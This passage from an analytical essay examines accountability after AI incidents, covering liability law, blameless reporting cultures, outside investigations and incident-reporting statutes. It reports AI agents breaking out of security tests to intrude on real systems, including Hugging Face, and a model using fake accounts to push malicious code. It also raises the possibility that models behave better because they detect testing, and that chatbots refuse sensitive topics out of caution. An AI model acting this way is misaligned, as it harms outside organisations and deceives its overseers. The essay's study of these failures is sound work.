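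Americans for Responsible Innovation also argues that such a law could probably have made OpenAI find and fix the weaknesses in ChatGPT for Teens before launch. This is less certain, because OpenAI had designed that version specifically for safety, and a legal duty to test does not guarantee that the tests will reveal the weaknesses.

One objection to a statutory duty of care is that companies already have one under negligence law, which is the premise of the lawsuits over chatbot users' deaths. But a victim who sues for negligence has to show an injury, while a regulator enforcing a statute could act when a company had failed to run a test. However, a phrase such as "reasonable care" gives a developer little guidance on how often a chatbot may be wrong about medicines. Regulators would have to write detailed standards, which might soon be out of date, or leave companies to guess.

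A vague duty could also make chatbots less useful. A company that faced penalties for bad conversations about suicide, but none for refusing to discuss it, might block the subject. A teenager who wanted to talk would then get a refusal or turn to a less careful service. Stronger age checks may also require everyone to prove their age, including adults who would rather not hand over an identity document.

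In the United States, free speech is probably the hardest obstacle to regulation. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked a California requirement that online businesses report on the risk of exposing children to harmful content, because it probably violated the First Amendment. Courts might uphold a duty to test a chatbot's design even if they would reject a duty to judge its ideas, although the Character.AI case showed how hard it is to separate the two.

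### Severity, publicity or proof of fault

Severity does not seem to be the main factor in how quickly regulators act. Florida sued about nine months after Adam Raine's parents did, and more than a year after his death. But the attorneys general wrote to OpenAI within two weeks of its disclosure about the Hugging Face incident, in which nobody was physically hurt. The comparison is imperfect because a letter takes much less work than a lawsuit.

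Officials also acted before they had proof of fault. The August letter relied on press reports and came before OpenAI's fullest account of the warnings it had missed. The FTC sent its subpoenas to collect evidence. Investigations should work this way, since regulators need to ask questions to find out whether anyone is at fault.

Publicity best fits the timing of regulators' actions. Walker (2026) reported in *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs* that the FTC's investigation became public amid scrutiny of security incidents the companies had not previously disclosed. The attorneys general linked to many news stories in their letter. However, serious incidents also get more coverage, and regulators can act only on what they know about, so a few prominent cases are not enough to separate the effects of publicity from those of severity. Researchers would need to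 compare incidents that did similar harm but received different amounts of coverage.

Politics may also influence the decision to sue. Only eight attorneys general sued in October, compared with 42 in the 2023 litigation against Meta, and seven of the eight are Republicans, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*. This suggests that the decision depends on more than the facts of an incident, though it does not make the allegations less likely to be true.

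Enforcement records are a poor guide to which companies cause the most harm. They leave out incidents that regulators never heard about and investigations they closed without an announcement. A large company with many customers and a long record of public promises is also an easier target for consumer law than a small one that promised nothing. Settlements leave fault undecided. In August 2026, Meta agreed to an $18 billion settlement that ended a trial over teenagers' addiction to social media, which shows that the states had leverage but not that Meta was at fault.

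## Whether blame helps or hinders learning the real causes

An incident can lead to firings, lawsuits and fines without making the next one less likely. People learn accurately from an incident when they accept an explanation that includes the causes whose removal would prevent a repeat. An explanation can be true without including any of those causes. In the pharmacy case, the mother did not read the leaflet, but persuading her to read leaflets would not protect the next customer who asks the chatbot about a decongestant.

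### One malicious package, explained three ways

Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package during one of Anthropic's security tests. Attributing the upload to malice, negligence or the model's own agency would suggest a different fix in each case.

| Explanation | Fixes it suggests | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Malice: someone opened the internet connection on purpose | Tighter access for staff, prosecution | Everything that went wrong by accident |
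| Negligence: the companies did not check the test properly | Checking connections, watching tests live, telling the model which systems are off limits | Why the model went to such lengths |
| Machine agency: the model pursued its task recklessly | Different training, tests for recklessness | Why a reckless model could reach the internet |

Nobody has produced evidence of malice, so searching for a saboteur probably wouldn't prevent another incident. The other two explanations both involve causes that matter. Anthropic believes the incident would not have happened if the test had been disconnected from the internet, and found that the safeguards on a released model, Claude Fable 5, would have blocked it. Changes to training could also have helped. Anthropic did not find a single root cause for the model's biased reasoning, but adding more alignment exercises to training reduced such reasoning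 on a new test.

Whether one fix is enough depends on which incidents count as repeats. Closing the internet connection would prevent another accident of the same kind, but it would not have helped at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), where, according to Anthropic, deliberate internet access was standard in cybersecurity tests at the time but no longer is. A company that accepted negligence as the only explanation would be prepared for another accidental connection but not for an incident where access was deliberate.

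### Why people hide mistakes

A pilot who misreads an altitude and corrects it in time may be the only person who knows about the mistake. If the pilot could lose their license for admitting it, the airline will probably never find out, and other pilots may misread the same display. NASA has therefore collected confidential reports from American pilots since 1976. The aviation regulator generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it within ten days, but this protection does not cover crimes or accidents.

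In 2001 Denmark passed a law protecting air traffic controllers who reported their own mistakes. Controllers filed more than 900 reports in the first year, up from about 15 the year before. This is strong evidence that fear of punishment had kept people quiet, but a count of reports does not measure safety. Commercial flying has become much safer over the decades, and Richards and colleagues cite the view that shared incident databases are responsible for much of this improvement. Aircraft and training also improved over the same period, so it is hard to say how much the reports contributed.

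Many hospitals have adopted a similar approach called "just culture". Managers console a nurse who makes an honest mistake, coach one who has drifted into a risky shortcut, and discipline one who knowingly ignores a serious danger. As in the Path Model, the response depends on what the person knew and could have done.

In the 1990s the researcher Amy Edmondson studied medication errors in eight hospital units and found higher recorded error rates in units with better-rated nurse managers, probably because nurses there felt safer admitting mistakes. A hospital that punished the units with the most recorded errors might have punished the most honest ones. Eight units are too few to show how large this effect usually is.

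Software engineers hold "blameless" reviews after a failure, in which they assume their colleagues acted sensibly on the information they had and ask what made the mistake easy to make. Evidence that these reviews help is limited because it comes mostly from companies' own experience and from surveys, which cannot easily separate the effects of the reviews from those of the other habits of well-run teams.

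Anthropic invoked "blameless postmortem culture" in July to spare its testing partner, saying it would approach the fixes as if it alone were responsible. Withholding blame works less well between a company and the people it has harmed. An employee who admits a mistake gives the employer information in return for protection, but a victim who agrees not to blame a company may get nothing.

### Seven sign-offs at Starbucks Korea

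Firing someone can end an inquiry too early. Engelland (2026) argues in *What a coffee tumbler tells us about responsibility in the AI era* that this happened at Starbucks Korea. In May 2026 the company promoted a tumbler called the Tank by declaring May 18 "Tank Day". On that date in 1980, South Korea's army used tanks and paratroopers against pro-democracy protesters in Gwangju and killed hundreds of civilians. The promotion's slogan, about slapping a desk with the tumbler, also recalled the death of a student activist in 1987. Police had tortured him to death but claimed that he dropped dead when an officer slapped a desk.

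The company blamed negligence. It said a hurried team had asked an AI for slogans and picked one, and nobody had thought about the date. The campaign then passed seven sign-offs, several from people who never opened the file, and the team skipped the legal review to save time. The company removed members of the team, and the head of Starbucks Korea was gone within a week. About 24,000 employees had to take history and sensitivity training, including baristas who had nothing to do with the campaign.

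Engelland borrows the safety researcher Sidney Dekker's distinction between two stories people tell after a failure. In the first, people find those closest to the mistake and punish them. In the second, they assume those involved were acting reasonably and ask why the mistake made sense to them. Dismissing the marketers does little to prevent a repeat, because their replacements could approve another slogan without opening the file. Engelland suggests the company could have asked the AI to check the finished campaign, and is confident the AI would have spotted the problem, but describes no test of this.

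The affair is weaker evidence that blame prevents learning. The company admitted the careless sign-offs during the public backlash, so blame did not keep them secret. Engelland also argues that an organization's leaders set its tolerance for risk, which is a reason to replace the leader. Engelland thinks the underlying problem remained after the dismissals, but to check this, an outsider would need to know whether the company changed its approval process.

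In a 2026 Thomson Reuters survey that Engelland cites, 47% of professionals thought the person who does work with AI is ultimately responsible for errors in it, rather than the firm or the tool. A firm whose managers think this way may find it easy to dismiss someone without changing the process.

### What blame can force a company to do

A company that expects to pay for harm has a reason to prevent it. In an invented example, a $1 million test would cut the chance of a $50 million harm from 5% to 1%. The test would prevent $2 million of harm on average, so it is worth running. But if victims usually recover only a fifth of their losses, it would save the company just $400,000, giving the company a financial reason to skip it. Blame can change that calculation if it leads to larger payments or lost customers. But the blame has to reach whoever could have ordered the test, so punishing a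 junior reviewer would not help.

When blame leads to a lawsuit, the prospect of damages can also fund an investigation. American injury lawyers often cover the cost of a case in return for a share of any damages, so a family like the one in the pharmacy case could afford to look into what the chain knew. A court can order the company to hand over internal documents, although a settlement may keep them from the public.

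Public pressure can get a company to disclose what went wrong faster than a lawsuit can. A week after OpenAI admitted that its models had broken into Hugging Face, Fortune (2026) reported that security researchers, executives and others in the industry were pressing it to share what it had learned. Four weeks later, in August, OpenAI published an account that described the missed warnings. It had already promised a technical report, so the pressure does not fully explain the disclosure.

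Blame could hinder learning if companies disclose less for fear that their admissions will be used against them in court. Direct evidence about AI companies is scarce, but hospitals offer a comparison. In 2001 the University of Michigan's health system began admitting errors to patients and offering compensation. New claims fell from about 7 to 4.5 per 100,000 patient encounters. Claims were also falling elsewhere in Michigan, so the policy may not explain the whole drop, but there was no sign of the surge in lawsuits that many hospitals feared.

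AI companies have kept publishing under legal pressure. OpenAI published its August account three weeks after 15 attorneys general told it to preserve its records, and Anthropic published its assessment of the AISI incident the same month the Federal Trade Commission confirmed its subpoenas. Both companies had already announced plans for these reports, though, and outsiders cannot see what the lawyers took out. Researchers could learn more by comparing how much companies disclose before and after a change in liability law, with unaffected companies as a control group.

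Protecting AI companies from lawsuits would not remove their other reasons for secrecy, such as keeping useful details from competitors. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions but redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that the details could help other AI developers.

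### When one company's failure reflects on its rivals

People may also draw conclusions about companies that had no part in an incident. The marketing researchers Longoni, Cian and Kyung studied failures of AI in government services and found that people generalize from one AI's failure to other AIs more than from one person's failure to other people. For example, if a benefits office's algorithm wrongly refuses a claim, people may lose more trust in another office's algorithm than they would lose in other clerks if a clerk had made the mistake.

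Wang and Laufer (2025) explain in *Managing spillover crises in the age of generative AI* how blame could spread to rival firms in the same way. This depends on how easily the incident brings another company to mind (accessibility) and how far it seems to reveal a problem with the whole category (diagnosticity). The pharmacy's bad advice would remind customers of other pharmacies' chatbots, and would count against them if customers thought all chatbots made such mistakes.

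In one of Wang and Laufer's examples, a robotaxi from General Motors' subsidiary Cruise injured a pedestrian, and distrust then spread to self-driving cars in general. In another, the scandal over Sports Illustrated's invented authors led to scrutiny of other publishers that used AI, such as BuzzFeed. These examples make the theory plausible, but they do not measure how much any rival's reputation suffered.

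Such generalizations are sometimes correct. By May 2026, METR had documented 44 incidents in which agents from major AI developers acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Anyone who guessed in July that another company's models had also broken into real systems, as OpenAI's had, would have been right.

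Wang and Laufer recommend that a company affected by a rival's technical failure emphasize that the problem is unique to the rival and explain how its own technology differs. They also recommend rigorous testing and outside certification beforehand. Without such checks, the company might reassure the public about a fault it shares. If Anthropic had said on July 21 that the problem was unique to its rival, it would have been wrong.

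### How one disclosure led to the next

The disclosures began when Hugging Face announced the break-in before it knew which model was responsible, as Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported. OpenAI then identified its own models. Two days later, Anthropic began reviewing its records of 141,006 test runs. It stopped all its cybersecurity tests the same day, and by the next day it had found three incidents, the earliest from April. Anthropic wrote that the two affected organizations it could reach had not noticed the intrusions.

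Without OpenAI's disclosure, these incidents might have stayed hidden for much longer. Anthropic needed to know how OpenAI's models had behaved before it could look for something similar, and that information was useful whether or not OpenAI deserved blame. Fear of being the next company in the headlines may have made the search more urgent.

An outside investigation by METR indirectly led Anthropic to a fourth incident. While gathering transcripts for METR in August, Anthropic noticed a set that its first search had missed, which included an incident from January. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. Anthropic reports no further cases of similar or worse severity. An independent check would still be useful because Claude was reviewing the conduct of other Claude models.

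### Twenty-four sources of risk behind one crash

The safety researcher Carl Macrae studied the 2018 crash in Tempe in which a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian. Richards and colleagues report that Macrae identified 24 sources of risk, which were structural, organizational, technological, epistemic (concerning what people knew) and cultural. He could find so many because official investigators had published detailed reports. Most AI incidents have no such reports, and news coverage rarely contains enough technical detail to replace them.

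In 2019, the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American transport accidents, found that the immediate cause of the crash was the safety driver's distraction by a phone. It also criticized Uber's poor assessment of safety risks, its weak supervision of drivers and Arizona's lack of oversight. Prosecutors charged the driver but not Uber. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received probation.

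The Uber driver was careless, but a replacement would also have spent hours watching an automated car with little supervision. Changing how Uber supervised its drivers would have protected more people. However, a company can use a list of 24 risks to suggest that everything contributed a little, so that no manager has to admit that one decision was a major cause. An investigation is most useful when it also identifies which changes would probably have prevented the crash.

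American law keeps the board's conclusions out of lawsuits for damages, so investigators can look for causes and leave it to the courts to decide who pays. No agency with comparable powers investigates AI incidents in general.

### What outside investigators may look at

AI companies negotiate with the people who investigate them. METR wants investigators to establish which safeguards were active, whether the agents deceived anyone or worked together, and whether particular training reinforced the behavior. According to The Decoder, METR says investigators need to rerun the models, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data. METR also wants them to remove parts of the training data and see how the behavior changes, which would directly test whether removing a suspected cause prevents a repeat. A full investigation could take months.

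OpenAI's outside investigators had much less time. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) explains that two people from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, spent six days at OpenAI. Except where the report notes it, OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions. They took no payment, but their agreement covered only how the agents had behaved, reasoned and collaborated. According to Redwood Research, the excluded topics included the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its planned repairs.

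The investigators could thus examine how the agents acted in detail but could say little about whether OpenAI was negligent. The evidence that OpenAI had missed warnings came from the company's own report, which the investigators did not see before publication and had no mandate to check. Someone who read only the independent investigation might conclude that the agents were the whole problem, even if everything in it was accurate.

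Anthropic's agreement with METR appears broader. It initially runs for eight weeks, can be extended, and covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. Employees may share confidential information with the investigators. METR does not appear to have published any findings on these incidents yet. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had also begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's, and that METR would publish its risk assessments.

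Closer investigation can make a model look better or worse. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* argues that a harmful action is not enough to prove misalignment, because researchers who looked further into worrying behavior have mostly found benign explanations. In Anthropic's incidents, the company's second explanation was less favorable to its models than its first. Both outcomes are reasons to wait for more evidence before attributing an incident to machine agency.

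Two investigators can also disagree about the same incident. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI agree that Mythos 5 was more aggressive than the other models they tested, but explain the better behavior of newer models differently. The newer models may have had better training, or they may have detected that they were being tested. If they only detected the test, the cause of the original behavior could still be present.

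Investigators also need the right records. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) divides the causes of incidents into system factors such as training data, contextual factors such as hostile text that the agent reads, and cognitive factors such as misunderstanding a request. It recommends that companies keep activity logs and information about the agent's tools. If the pharmacy chain had not recorded which web pages its chatbot read, nobody could tell whether someone had planted the false advice or the model had invented it.

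### Legal duties to report incidents

A legal duty to report can make a company disclose information it would rather keep private. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the authorities without undue delay. The Act defines such incidents mainly by actual harm, such as death, serious damage to health or property, or major disruption of critical infrastructure. An accompanying voluntary code sets deadlines, including five days for a serious cybersecurity breach involving the model.

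Since January 2026, California has required developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. These incidents include a loss of control over a model that causes death or injury, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer outside a test. The Hugging Face breach may not qualify, because it hurt nobody physically and began during a test.

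California exempts these reports from its public records law and will publish anonymized summaries instead. As with the pilots' reports, confidentiality may encourage candor, but the public may not learn which company was involved.

Reporting incidents only after confirmed harm wastes the chance to learn from near misses. If a pharmacy chain's chatbot gave dangerous advice 100 times and a pharmacist caught it each time, the chain might have nothing to report until a customer was hospitalized.

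A bill in the US Congress has a similar weakness. Two representatives introduced the bipartisan AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI's disclosure, and it cites the Hugging Face breach as an example. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* points out that developers would have to report only a short list of events, such as 10 or more deaths, $100 million in damage or a loss of control, and only when these occurred outside structured testing. OpenAI's agents broke out during a structured test, so the bill might not have required a report on the incident it cites. Its draft is dated July 13, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the breach.
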